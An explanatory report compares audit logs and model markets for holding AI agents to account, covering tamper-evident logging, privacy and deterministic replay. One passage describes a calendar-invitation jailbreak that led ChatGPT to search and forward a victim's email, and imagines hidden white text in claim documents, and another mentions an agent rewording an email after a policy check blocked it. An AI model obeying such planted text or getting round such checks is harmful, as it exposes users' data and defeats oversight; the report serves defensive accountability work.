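# Holding AI systems to account: audit logs compared with model markets and spot checks

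## Two ways to hold an AI system to account

An AI system is accountable if people can establish what it did, judge that against a standard, and attach consequences to whoever is responsible. There are two main designs for doing this when a system makes more decisions than people can check. In the first, the organisation that runs the system (its operator) keeps an audit log, a time-ordered record of what went in, what the system did, who approved it and what came out. An auditor can later retrieve any decision and judge it. In the second, a model market, many AI models answer the same questions, people carefully judge a few of the answers, and the models that come closest to the human judgement gain influence over the rest. Audit logs grew out of bookkeeping and computer security. Vitalik Buterin recently proposed the model market. He is a co-founder of Ethereum, a blockchain (a ledger that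 many computers keep jointly, with no central owner).

Imagine a benefits office whose AI system decides 1,000,000 claims a year, about 4,000 every working day. A claimant sends in a form with payslips and a rent agreement. The system reads them, looks up the claimant's earnings in the tax records, applies the benefit rules, grants or refuses the claim, and sends a letter.

The part that reads and writes is a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. By itself it only produces text. To look up earnings, it writes a request in a fixed format, called a tool call. Ordinary software around the model runs the request against the tax database and returns the result as text. An AI system that acts through tool calls as well as producing text is called an agent. The office's agent makes separate tool calls to fetch the earnings, release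 a payment and send the letter.

*No One to Blame* (2026) contrasts older AI tools such as classifiers, which carry out one strictly defined task, with agents, which pursue open-ended goals over long periods with very little human involvement. Deciding benefit claims is more limited than that, but the office's agent does move money. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that once software can issue payments or send messages, its failures are no longer limited to bad text, and testing the model before release does not deal with all of them.

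### Who answers to whom

The usual definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, in which Bovens asked whether the European Union had too little of it and needed a definition narrow enough to test. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* sets these out as successive steps and adds that the consequences may be positive as well as negative. This matters for model markets, which work largely by reward.

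*LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, breaks the definition into five elements: an actor, a forum, the standards for judging the actor's conduct, a process for calling the actor to explain, and the implications that follow. The relation holds only if all five are present. In the benefits office, the standards are the benefit rules, and the forum might be an appeals tribunal, a national audit body or a parliament. The actor is less obvious. The office chose to let software decide claims, but an outside firm may have supplied the model, and each can blame the other. *No One to Blame* draws on an earlier account by Wieringa in which developers and users may all have to explain themselves, to several kinds of forum.

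Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies a shorter test, which is whether the forum can get information about what the actor did, discuss it with the actor, and impose a sanction. Kun concludes that in too many cases people can do none of this with today's AI. A claimant who asks why the office refused her and gets back a form letter has not obtained the information needed for the first step.

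### One claim and a million claims

Suppose that in March the agent refuses a woman's claim because its tool call fetched the earnings of another person with the same name. To get her money, she needs somebody to find out what happened in her case. Knowing that the office decided most other claims correctly doesn't help her.

The minister in charge of the office worries instead about whether the system as a whole refuses too many people. A random sample can do much to answer that question, though no single case can settle it. Reviewers select 1,000 of the year's claims, giving every claim the same chance of selection, and decide each one afresh. If they disagree with the system on 30, it has probably got about 3% of all claims wrong, or some 30,000 a year, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size.

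But the reviewers have found only thirty of those 30,000 people, and the chance that they drew the woman's claim was 1 in 1,000. Appeals have the opposite weakness. If she appeals and wins, the tribunal corrects her case but the fault in the tool call remains. Other people with common names keep losing their benefits because of it, and many of them may never complain.

Correcting one person's decision and making sure the whole system works properly are separate aims, and a design can do well on one and badly on the other. Audit logs start from individual decisions, while model markets start from large numbers of decisions taken together.

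### Recording everything

Financial auditors did not see the sales and purchases they check, so they trace figures in the accounts back to ledgers, invoices and bank statements. Operating systems and databases similarly record who logged in, which file changed and when, and investigators go through these records after a break-in or a fraud. An audit log for an AI system extends this record-keeping to the documents the model received, the tool calls it made, the approvals people gave and the final decision.

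In the woman's case, an auditor would open the entries for her claim, find the request to the tax database, and see that the earnings it returned belonged to someone else. This works only if the log contains the right details and nobody has altered it since.

Nian and colleagues make the most uncompromising case for this design. In their example, a company's agent reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. They write that in most agent systems now in use, nobody can say with confidence what happened, whether the system complied with policy, or who or what was responsible, because the records leave out retries, approvals and handoffs between agents.

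They distinguish three terms that people often confuse. Accountability is the goal. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence, and auditing means reconstructing what the system did from that evidence. They claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability.

Whether that is true depends on what accountability requires. They define it as determining whether the system complied with policy and assigning responsibility where it did not. By that definition the claim is nearly self-evident, since nobody can reach a finding about the March refusal without evidence of it. But Bovens's definition also provides for consequences, which a log cannot impose by itself. A log can go unread for years while the agent keeps mixing up people with the same name. Someone who cares mainly about the million claims might also reply that the office doesn't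 need an explanation of each refusal if bad models reliably lose their influence. The model market relies on something like that argument.

### Letting models compete

*Distilled Human Judgment: Reifying AI Alignment*, by an employee of the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the blockchain's development, explains the idea most simply. A teacher has 1,000 assignments to grade but can grade only 100. Many models grade all 1,000. The model whose grades best match the teacher's on those 100 wins, and its grades are used for all 1,000. The people who submit models don't know which assignments the teacher graded, so their models have to grade all of them well.

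In the benefits office, a dozen models from different developers would each decide every claim. Jurors, the people whose judgement counts as the reference answer, would decide perhaps 1,000 of the claims. A scoring rule would compare the models' decisions with the jurors' and give the closest models the most weight in deciding the rest.

The same post describes two hypothetical companies. One has a single model trained on data from its top executives, and any change to it needs a core team's permission. The other has a marketplace to which any team, or an outsider, can submit a model. Its executives still make some decisions by hand and check which models' decisions match theirs. The post calls this selectively giving power to aligned AI, and defines aligned as conforming best with human spot checks. This definition is thin, because if the executives have favourites, the model that best copies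 their favouritism wins. Similarly, a jury prejudiced against some group of claimants would promote the models that reproduce its prejudice.

Buterin came to the idea in stages. In January 2024 he sorted the ways of combining AI with blockchains by risk. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin details four ways cryptocurrency and AI can overlap* reports that he thought it most promising to keep a mechanism's rules roughly the same and let AIs take part as players. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes his November 2024 writing on "info finance", in which you start from a fact you want to know, then design a market to draw that information out of traders. A prediction market on an election is the familiar example. He expected AI to extend the method to millions of questions too minor for people to bother betting on.

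Vitalik Buterin calls the version with a jury "distilled human judgement". He proposed it in a February 2025 essay, *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*, and restated the approach in a post on 13 September 2025, which ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* reproduces in part. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls 'AI governance' a "bad idea"*, he described an open market where different developers contribute models and anyone can trigger a spot check that a human jury evaluates.

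A check that "anyone can trigger" differs from the one in the example of the teacher and her 100 assignments. If the woman could trigger a check herself, it would work like an appeal and might well catch her case. But people trigger checks on decisions they already suspect, so the results are not a random sample and give no fair estimate of how often the system goes wrong. A benefits office that wanted both an appeal process and a fair estimate would have to run triggered and random checks and keep the results separate.

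Buterin developed the idea for decisions with lower stakes than an individual's claim. An early trial, Deep Funding, divides money among the open-source software projects that Ethereum depends on. If a project gets 0.4% of the fund when a jury would have given it 0.5%, it loses a little money that it had no right to. The mini-markets he described in November 2024 were also for decisions that individually have relatively low consequence, according to the passage quoted by the news site BeInCrypto. A wrongly refused claim can leave someone unable to pay the rent. The market may still be a good way to choose the office's models, but its origins give no reason to think that it protects individual claimants.

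### Buterin's case against a single model

Buterin objects to picking the best available model and building it into the system, because such a model is a single point of failure and is not neutral, simple or stable.

Buterin's September post, about failure under attack, replied to Eito Miyamura, the head of a data governance company. Miyamura had shown how to attack users through ChatGPT soon after it gained access to people's calendars and email. The attacker sends a calendar invitation containing a jailbreak, which is text that gets a model to drop its restrictions. The victim does not have to accept the invitation. When the victim asks ChatGPT for help preparing for the day, it processes the invitation, and the attacker can then have it search the victim's private email and send on what it finds. Buterin wrote that if an AI allocates funds, people will likewise put a jailbreak plus "gimme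 all the money" wherever they can.

In the benefits office, such an attack would be a line of white text on a white background in a rent agreement. If one model decides every claim, a line that fools it can be reused in many other claims. With a dozen models, the line has to fool enough of them to change the result. Buterin also argued that developers and outside speculators have an incentive to spot a model that goes wrong, because both can profit from doing so. How much protection using several models gives depends on how different they are, since models trained on much the same text may be fooled by the same line.

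The rest of the objection goes back to an older idea, which Buterin set out in a January 2020 essay, *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle* (Buterin, 2020). A mechanism is credibly neutral if anyone can see from its design that it does not discriminate for or against particular people. The essay begins by observing that people who resent a government for spending 5% of GDP on chosen projects often accept that it moves far more wealth by enforcing property rights, which do not name particular beneficiaries. Kleros, an online dispute-resolution service that has adopted the principle, lists Buterin's four rules: the mechanism should not have specific people or outcomes written into it, anyone should be able to read its code and verify that it runs as written, it should be simple, and it should not change too often.

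A built-in model does badly on all four. Naming one company's model in the office's procedures builds in that company and whatever leanings the model picked up in training. Publishing the model so that outsiders can verify it also lets cheats practise against it. The Defiant's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Synergies Between AI and Blockchains* reports that Buterin raised this worry in 2024 about AI that explains transactions to users, because scammers have unlimited access to the same model. Nobody can tell how a large model will behave by inspecting the numbers inside it. Better models keep appearing, so the office must either stay with an old one or keep rewriting its rules. In a model market, the models can change every month without changing the rule for choosing among them, which fits on a page.

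This is a good argument against giving one model permanent charge of the office, but a weaker argument that a market is neutral. Somebody has to appoint the jurors and write their instructions, and that person gains much of the influence that the market took from the model's maker. Each competing model is also as hard to inspect as a single one, so the woman still cannot see why a model refused her, even though the public can see why it has the weight it has. The argument also doesn't count against audit logs, which an operator can keep whether it runs one model or several.

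### Four questions to put to each design

Cost is the first concern for most operators. A log adds a small cost to each of the million claims and a large one to each claim an auditor opens. A market requires running every model on every claim and paying jurors for careful work.

Both methods can leave a mistake undiscovered for some time. If auditors open the log only when someone complains, the fault with common names may last until a claimant appeals. In a market it lasts at least until a spot check finds it. Models can also speed up human review. The Ethereum Foundation employee proposes a competition to predict which posts on the social network X will receive a "community note", a correction written by users. Notes take about five hours on average to appear, and the employee hopes that sending the likeliest posts to human reviewers early could cut this to as little as 30 minutes. That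 figure is a target, since the employee was still looking for collaborators to set up the trial.

Being able to reconstruct a past decision matters most to the woman in the example and to any court that hears her case. The market's scores don't help her with this because they show how often each model agreed with the jury, not whose earnings the tool call fetched in March.

Finally, the two methods differ in who judges the AI system. With a log, an auditor or tribunal judges from evidence that the operator usually holds, so much depends on who gets to see it. In a market, jurors judge, and their reading of the rules becomes the standard for a million people. CryptoSlate reports that Buterin expects language models to help the jurors. If the helper is closely related to the models being judged, it may lead the jurors to make the very mistakes they are meant to catch.

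## What an audit log must record and how alteration is detected

Nian and colleagues set five conditions that a log must meet before an auditor can judge a case like the refusal in March. The auditor must be able to recover the actions taken, decide whether they complied with the rules, and trace who was responsible. The log must also cover the context of those actions, and the evidence must be intact. They argue that if any condition fails, the audit's finding is either incomplete or untrustworthy.

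### The five conditions

To reconstruct an action, an auditor needs its details as well as a record that it happened. Suppose the office's log has an entry for every request to the tax database but omits the name the agent searched for and the earnings that came back. Nobody could tell from the log that the agent had fetched another person's earnings. Nian and colleagues therefore measure separately how many of the relevant actions appear in the log and how many of the details needed to reconstruct them are kept.

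Context includes failed attempts, retries, approvals and handovers between agents. In one example, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, the agent changes the wording, and a person approves the second version. If the log holds only the email that went out, an auditor can't tell whether the agent did its job normally or evaded the check. A log that captures nine out of ten stages may be missing one step or a thousand, so the amount of activity in the missing stages is also measured.

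Compliance is decidable if someone can tell from the log alone whether the agent kept a given rule. Responsibility is traceable if the log connects the component that carried out an action to the person or organisation that initiated it. That connection is easily lost. If the office's agent passes the earnings check to a second agent, which picks a tool made by another firm, the log may show only the second agent's request. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes sending audit information along with the task, so that separate logs can connect what the user wanted with what each agent had permission to do and what it did.

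Nian and colleagues grade the protection of evidence from 0 to 3. At level 0, people can change entries without leaving a trace. At level 1, the storage system prevents anyone from deleting or reordering entries. Level 2 links the entries by hashes (explained below), and level 3 adds digital signatures, which outsiders can check without relying on the operator's system. A signature can reveal only changes made after signing, so one added in June would not show whether somebody had rewritten the March entries in April.

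Protection at level 3 need not slow an agent down much. Aegis, a tool that some of the same researchers built, intercepts tool calls before they run and writes signed, linked records of them. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, but it recorded only which component made the call, not the full chain of responsibility behind it. Nian and colleagues have not yet audited a real system from start to finish under all five conditions, and they don't specify what score on each measure is high enough.

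### One missing field

Suppose the office has a rule that a caseworker must approve every refusal before the letter goes out. To check it, the auditor needs a record of each refusal, its approval and the time of both. If the log format has no field for approvals, the entry for an approved refusal is identical to the entry for one that nobody reviewed, and the auditor cannot tell whether the office followed the rule. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record.

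The gap affects every refusal that year and every other rule about approvals, such as one requiring a senior caseworker to approve refusals of large claims. Logging ten times as many events would not help.

In the formal version, each rule requires a set of fields. Nian and colleagues define a rule as decidable only when the log preserved all of these fields somewhere among the steps that could bear on the rule. It follows in a few lines that a rule is undecidable if even one required field is missing from all of those steps. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this result isn't deep. Its practical use is as a warning to whoever designs the log, since nobody can add a missing field to entries already recorded.

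The definition is a little too strict for rules with several parts. If the office must both approve a refusal and send the letter within 14 days, a letter sent on day 20 proves a violation whether or not anyone logged an approval. But without the approval field, the office could never prove that it had followed the rule.

A blank approval field could mean that nobody approved the refusal, or that the approval system was down and failed to report. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, argues that a log must distinguish a missing record from a record that nothing happened, because an auditor who confuses the two will reach false conclusions. The office could make this distinction by writing an explicit entry whenever a refusal goes out unapproved.

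All of this applies to rules that a computer can check. Adding fields to the log will not settle whether the refusal letter was clear enough for the woman to understand.

### Eight fields for each action

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a log with eight fields for each action. For the request for the woman's earnings, the fields would hold the following.

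| Field | Contents | In the woman's case |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The tool and inputs that the model proposed | A request for her earnings |
| Policy evaluation | The automatic checks that ran, their verdicts and the version of the policy | A check that the agent may read tax records |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and what they saw on the screen | None needed for a search |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | The search that reached the tax database |
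| Effects | What came back or changed | The other person's earnings |
| Context provenance | The documents and earlier results that the agent used, and whether it was a test or live system | Her form and payslips |
| Code provenance | Hashes identifying the versions of the agent and its tools | The March version of the search tool |
| Delegation provenance | Which agent asked for the action, and with what authority | Blank if the office's agent acted alone |

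Storing the intent, the execution and the effects separately helps an auditor locate a fault. Suppose the model called the search tool with the woman's national insurance number to find her earnings, but the tool dropped the number and searched by name. Comparing the intent with the execution would show that the fault was in the tool. If both contained only her name, the auditor would look at the model or its instructions instead.

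Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude from the log the written reasoning that many models produce before they act. This text varies between providers and model versions, it can contain private information or trade secrets, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. Under international guidance published in July 2026, however, developers should log how an agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected, and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions.

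The auditor can find the mistake in the woman's case from the search and its result, without the agent's reasoning. In another claim, the agent might have the right earnings but misread the rent agreement. The eight fields would then show which documents the agent used and that it refused the claim, but not how it reached that decision. The reasoning would at least suggest where to look, although a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe what produced its answer. An office that decides claims about people's income probably has good grounds to keep the reasoning, if its contract allows, and to treat it as a lead to check.

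*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a record that includes the messages exchanged in a session. Another proposal, described below, stores a hash of the reasoning. An auditor can use the hash to confirm that a text the office produces later is the original, but can't read the reasoning if the office has thrown the text away.

### Histories of models and logs of actions

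*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) concentrates on the model's history: what data went into it, how it performed in tests, who released it and which settings changed afterwards. In one of the paper's scenarios, a bank's assistant steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which version was running, what instructions it had and who had approved its release. Banks tend to have this information scattered across software tools and email threads.

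Their log records people's decisions alongside technical events. A manager who approves a release, waives a normal check or vouches for a licence must enter a reason and state what the decision covers. If the model comes from an outside supplier, the supplier can publish a signed reference to an entry in its own log, with a version number and a few hashes. The bank can then link the two histories without seeing the supplier's secrets.

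In the benefits office, such a log might reveal that a new version went live on 1 March and that a manager had waived a test involving common names. It would not show whose earnings the agent fetched, since it records individual requests mainly as hashes and short summaries. Nian and colleagues similarly object that the log covers a model's training and release but not an agent's tool calls, retries and handovers. The office would need this log as well as a log of the agent's actions, because one bad release can explain thousands of wrong refusals.

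*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format for recording agents' actions. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no official standing. Every entry must identify the agent, its version, the session, the type of action and the outcome, and must contain the hash of the previous entry.

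Sharif's March 2026 version did not require software to write an entry before an action. A company could therefore satisfy the format with a log written entirely afterwards, which would not show that the agent had to pass any check before acting. The August revision requires an entry beforehand whenever a policy check denies a decision or passes it to a person. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, it also requires an entry before the agent changes outside data, sends a message or moves money, and a second entry should record the result. In the benefits office, that would mean one entry before each payment and another after it.

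Sharif's format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and requires hashes instead. An auditor looking into the March refusal would find only a hash of what the tax database returned, and would have to get the earnings from a separate store. If the office hadn't kept one, the auditor could confirm from the log that the search took place, but not that it found the wrong person.

No settled standard has yet resolved these differences. Sharif's draft describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, but the *Artificial intelligence* project page of DIN, Germany's standards body, gives the standard's subject as event logging in AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that this standard had reached its final draft and that a related European one was at an earlier stage. Both standards are relevant to the legal duty to keep logs.

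### How hashes expose a changed entry

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length called a hash. Most of these proposals use SHA-256, whose hashes are 32 bytes long. The same data always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

Take four entries from the woman's claim:

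1. The agent asks the tax database for her earnings.
2. The database returns the earnings of another person with the same name.
3. The agent refuses the claim.
4. The agent sends the letter.

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If an official later edits entry 2 to hide whose earnings came back, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 3. The official can put the new hash into entry 3, but this changes the hash of entry 3, which then no longer matches the one stored in entry 4. If entry 4 is the last entry and the official corrects it too, all the hashes match again.

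The last entry is even easier to change, because no later entry contains its hash. A chain therefore protects the log only if somebody keeps a recent hash where the official cannot change it.

Checking a chain also means working through every entry in it. A Merkle tree lets an auditor check one entry without seeing the others. Write H for the hash function and || for joining two pieces of data end to end. The tree for the four entries takes three steps:

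1. Hash each entry, giving a, b, c and d.
2. Hash them in pairs, giving p = H(a || b) and q = H(c || d).
3. Hash the two results together, giving the root, M = H(p || q).

To prove that entry 2 belongs to the tree, the office gives the auditor the entry and the hashes a and q. The auditor hashes the entry to get b, joins it to a and hashes again to get p, then joins p to q and hashes once more. If the result equals M, the entry is the original. The auditor needs only two extra hashes here, and would need 20 for a tree of a million entries.

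The Flight Recorder uses both methods. It links the entries in a chain, closes a batch after a fixed number of them, and builds a Merkle tree over each batch. It then chains the batches together. If M_t is the root of batch t, the chained root is

R_t = H(M_t || R_(t-1)).

The first batch has no predecessor, so 32 bytes of zeros replace the earlier root. If the four entries above make up batch 0, then R_0 = H(M_0 || zeros). The next four entries give M_1, and R_1 = H(M_1 || R_0), so R_1 depends on all eight entries. If the office later removes all of batch 1, it can no longer reproduce R_2 from what is left. Somebody who has kept only the latest 32-byte chained root can check the entire log up to that point.

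### Who keeps the root

An office that keeps the only copy of the root can replace the log and the root together. It can also keep two logs, one with the mix-up and one without, and show each to a different reader. Either deception would pass every check described so far. Somebody else therefore has to hold the root. Bindschaedler and colleagues compare candidates for this role, including a log service, which publishes a list it can only add to, and a timestamping authority, which signs a hash together with the time it received the hash.

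| Who keeps the root | What people must trust | What the parties must agree on first | Who can check an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | The operator | Nothing | Only the operator |
| An agreed log service | The organisation running it | Which service to use | Anyone with a proof from the service |
| A timestamping authority | The authority | Which authority to use | Anyone with the authority's certificate |
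| A public blockchain | That the blockchain keeps running and nobody can rewrite it | No particular keeper | Anyone with the entry and its proof |

Anchoring, which means storing a root on a blockchain, is most useful when two organisations have a dispute and did not choose a neutral party beforehand. A person checking the log still has to know which blockchain account belongs to the operator, and has to get the entry and its proof from somewhere else, because the blockchain holds only the root.

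The benefits office has less need of a blockchain if a national audit body already has the right to inspect it, because the office can send that body a root every hour. Another IETF draft takes this approach and has an independent custodian run the log service. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that an agreed service or a timestamping authority may be simpler and cheaper when two parties already share an auditor, but they did not test these alternatives against the blockchain.

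### How the Flight Recorder performed

Most of the tests used artificial workloads of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 tool calls that mixed file changes, database queries, approvals and other actions. Bindschaedler and colleagues also replayed 38 actions from five real runs of SWE-agent, an agent for fixing software bugs. To measure the cost of anchoring, they made 100 transactions on a test version of Base, a network that handles transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and later settles them there.

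In one test, researchers tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten different places. Plain logging detected nothing. The hash chain detected every reordering but only nine in ten edits and nine in ten deletions, because it missed changes to the last entry. Adding Merkle trees raised detection of edits and deletions to 100%, since the tree over the final batch included the last entry. Only anchoring exposed a second, competing log, and it did so in all ten trials. None of the versions raised a false alarm.

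These rates follow from how hashes work, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software works as designed. The log also divided exactly into batches of 100, whereas in daily use the newest entries would often be in an unfinished batch that has no tree yet.

For each event, the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds (millionths of a second) and used 512 bytes of storage, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. It therefore added about 27 microseconds, not the 48 or so given in the paper's summary, which is the total time. The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds or more, because the software prepares and signs a blockchain transaction whenever a batch closes. Even that is short compared with the seconds a language model may take to answer.

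Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network of the same type as Base. Larger batches cost less but leave more events exposed, because an intruder can still rewrite whatever the system has logged since the last anchored root. At one event a second, batches of 10 would cost $22.95 on the cheaper network and expose up to 10 seconds of events, while batches of 1,000 would cost 23 cents and expose up to about 17 minutes. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured how much computation each transaction used but assumed the fees and the price of Ethereum's currency, so the dollar figures could change a great deal.

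They also planted failures in artificial logs and compared two ways of finding them: searching plain logs for words and looking up values in the eight fields. A word search for the automatic check that had let a harmful action through returned 79 entries, of which one was correct (a precision of 0.013). A word search for the handover between agents returned 13, again with one correct (0.077). Looking up the fields returned only the correct entry both times (1.0).

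An auditor with a year of the office's logs would notice that difference. But the researchers wrote the questions themselves, knew what they had hidden, and compared their format with plain text instead of a mature logging product. Some of the improvement comes from having a proper search tool, which an operator could add without hashes.

### Intact records can still be incomplete or false

Hashes cannot reveal an action that was never logged. If an engineer at the office releases payments through an old program that bypasses the recorder, the remaining entries still form an unbroken chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that they do not try to guarantee completeness. Their chained roots reveal the loss of a whole batch, but not the omission of one event before the recorder closes a batch.

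They suggest running the software that handles tool calls inside protected hardware, which can prove to outsiders that it is running an unmodified program. This would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they haven't built it. Sharif's paired entries also help, because an entry authorising a payment with no later entry for its result is an obvious gap. An auditor can also compare the log with records that the office doesn't control. The tax authority probably keeps a list of searches, and the bank certainly keeps one of payments. A payment that appears at the bank but not in the log proves that the log is incomplete.

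Entries can also be false from the start. An intruder who takes over the office's server in May can't alter what the office anchored in April without being detected, but can write false entries from then on, and these will link together correctly. A dishonest operator can do the same. Sharif recommends that a component separate from the agent write the log, reasoning that it has no incentive to leave anything out. That reasoning applies when the agent misbehaves, but not when the office does, if the office runs both. Sharif also advises giving a compliance team or an outside auditor control of a second copy that nobody can edit. This is better protection, especially if the team does not report to the managers whose decisions it may have to examine.

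An operator can also delay sending out its roots after something goes wrong, to gain time to rewrite the latest entries, so someone has to watch for late roots. If the office loses the entries themselves, the root proves that a log existed, but the entries can't be recovered from it.

### Keeping the log private

A log that lets an auditor reconstruct the woman's claim contains her earnings, her rent and perhaps details of her health, as well as the earnings of a stranger who never applied for anything. Ojewale and colleagues recommend keeping personal details out of the main log where possible, linking it to fuller records with more restricted access, and logging who looks at those records. They also warn that a log meant to hold AI systems to account should not become a way to monitor the office's staff.

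Replacing data with hashes gives little privacy when the data is short and predictable. Nobody can recover the text of a long letter from its hash, but if the office hashes a monthly earnings figure by itself, a computer can hash every plausible figure in moments and see which one matches. Sharif's draft states that its hashes cannot be reversed, which is true mathematically but does not prevent this kind of guessing. The draft does tell operators to treat hashed personal data as subject to erasure requests.

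The Flight Recorder encrypts the full content of each event and stores it apart from the log, which holds only a short record with a hash of the content. The office keeps one master secret. The software uses it to derive a key for each batch, then uses the batch key to derive a separate key for each event. If an auditor needs three events from the woman's claim, the office hands over three keys, which can't open anybody else's events. This is called selective disclosure. The auditor decrypts the three events, checks them against the hashes in the log, and follows the Merkle tree up to the anchored root.

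It depends on the office's cooperation, since the office holds all the keys. It also offers little protection if a court orders the office to hand over a batch key, because that key opens every event in the batch, including those of people not involved in the case.

Erasing one person's data is awkward for much the same reason. Destroying the key to a single event has no effect while the batch key can regenerate that key. Destroying the batch key makes the other events in the batch unreadable unless the office first secures them with new keys. The office also has to deal with the master secret, because it can regenerate the batch key. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that this kind of erasure would satisfy European data protection law.

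Sharif's format instead replaces an erased entry with a marker that gives the reason for the deletion and the hash of the original, so that the rest of the chain can still be verified. An office could misuse this by erasing an embarrassing entry and citing the privacy of the person it concerns. The marker would show the deletion, and an auditor would have to ask whether that person had requested it. Tallam points out a related difficulty with routine deletion of old entries. The operator must either keep enough hashes to check what remains or accept that nobody can verify the log before a certain date. Entries should not become unverifiable until the last possible appeal has passed.

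## Reconstructing a past decision from the record

If the woman appeals, the tribunal may ask the office to reconstruct the March refusal, which could mean four different things. The tribunal may want to know what happened, in this case that the agent fetched another person's earnings and refused the claim. It may want the office to rerun the decision to see whether the agent refuses the claim again. It may ask whether the wrong earnings caused the refusal, since the woman might have had too much in savings to qualify anyway. Or it may ask why the model acted as it did, for example why it accepted a tax record that contradicted her payslips.

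A complete log is enough to establish what happened. To rerun the decision, the office also needs the model and its software as they were in March. It usually has to change something and rerun the decision to find the cause. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell why a language model chose one answer over another, although its written reasoning can help.

### Why the same claim can get two answers

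A language model calculates a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software around it turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random, favoring the more likely ones. Because of this random choice, called sampling, the same claim can produce different letters or even different decisions. An operator can turn sampling off by setting the "temperature" to 0, which makes the software pick the most likely token every time.

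The output of commercial models still varies at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so adding a long list of numbers in a different order can give a different total. With three digits, for example, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes to 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. The lab also multiplied the same matrices 1,000 times on a graphics chip of the kind that runs these models, and got exactly the same result every time. This is evidence against the explanation many engineers gave, that the output varies because the chip's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable order.

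The main cause is batching. A server handles requests from many users together, and its software divides up the arithmetic differently for large and small batches. The woman's claim could therefore get slightly different scores on a busy Monday than on a quiet Sunday. This rarely matters, but if two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards depends on that token. According to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different texts. After the lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size could not affect the results, it got the same text every time.

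The hardware a model runs on can also change its answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size with sampling turned off, and found that accuracy and answer length varied between them. Storing numbers with 32 bits instead of 16 removed nearly all the variation, but it takes more memory and time.

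### What an exact replay needs

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as running deterministically if two requests with the same prompt and the same starting state of the random sampler get identical scores, bit for bit, however the server schedules them. The definition holds fixed the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the number formats, and everything about the hardware and software that affects the values.

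The office would have to keep all of this, along with the full prompt and the sampler's state. It would also need the results each tool returned in March, because a new search of the tax database in September might find a corrected record. If an outside firm supplied the model and has since replaced that version, an exact replay is impossible unless the firm kept a copy.

Two widely used programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, have modes intended to be deterministic. Qin and colleagues tested four set-ups of these modes while varying the batches and other scheduling choices. Three of the four gave identical scores throughout with a small Llama model, but all four produced mismatches in every type of test with a small Gemma model. Their own program, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also have a computer-checked proof that scheduling cannot change Vosti's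 scores, although it assumes that some components, including the compiler, work correctly.

Running a model deterministically used to slow it down considerably. In January 2026, *LLM-42* (2026) reported that a single deterministic request could cut the output of a whole batch by 56%, and suggested that this was why operators mostly kept determinism for debugging. *CoRun* (2026) measured losses of up to 74% with the usual method. By November, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had reduced the added time per token to between 4% and 17%, whereas existing deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. An office that runs its own model can probably accept the smaller delay.

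An office that rents a model over the internet doesn't control the batches, but it can repeat the decision many times. Suppose it runs the woman's claim 100 times with the other person's earnings and gets 98 refusals, then 100 times with her own earnings and gets 3. The tribunal would learn more from this than from one exact replay of the original refusal. An exact replay mainly proves that the logged input produced the logged output, which is useful if someone suspects the office of rewriting either, but it doesn't show whether the decision was correct.

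### Reading the log to find the fault

In the woman's case, anyone who reads the right two entries can see the fault. A fault is much harder to find when a claim passes through several agents and a hundred steps, so researchers have tried giving the log to a language model and asking which agent went wrong and where.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset, a widely used test of tracing a failure to its source in the logs. It contains 184 logs of failed attempts to answer a question, taken from 127 systems of agents working together. Three experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. Each expert spent 23 to 31 hours on the labeling and was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

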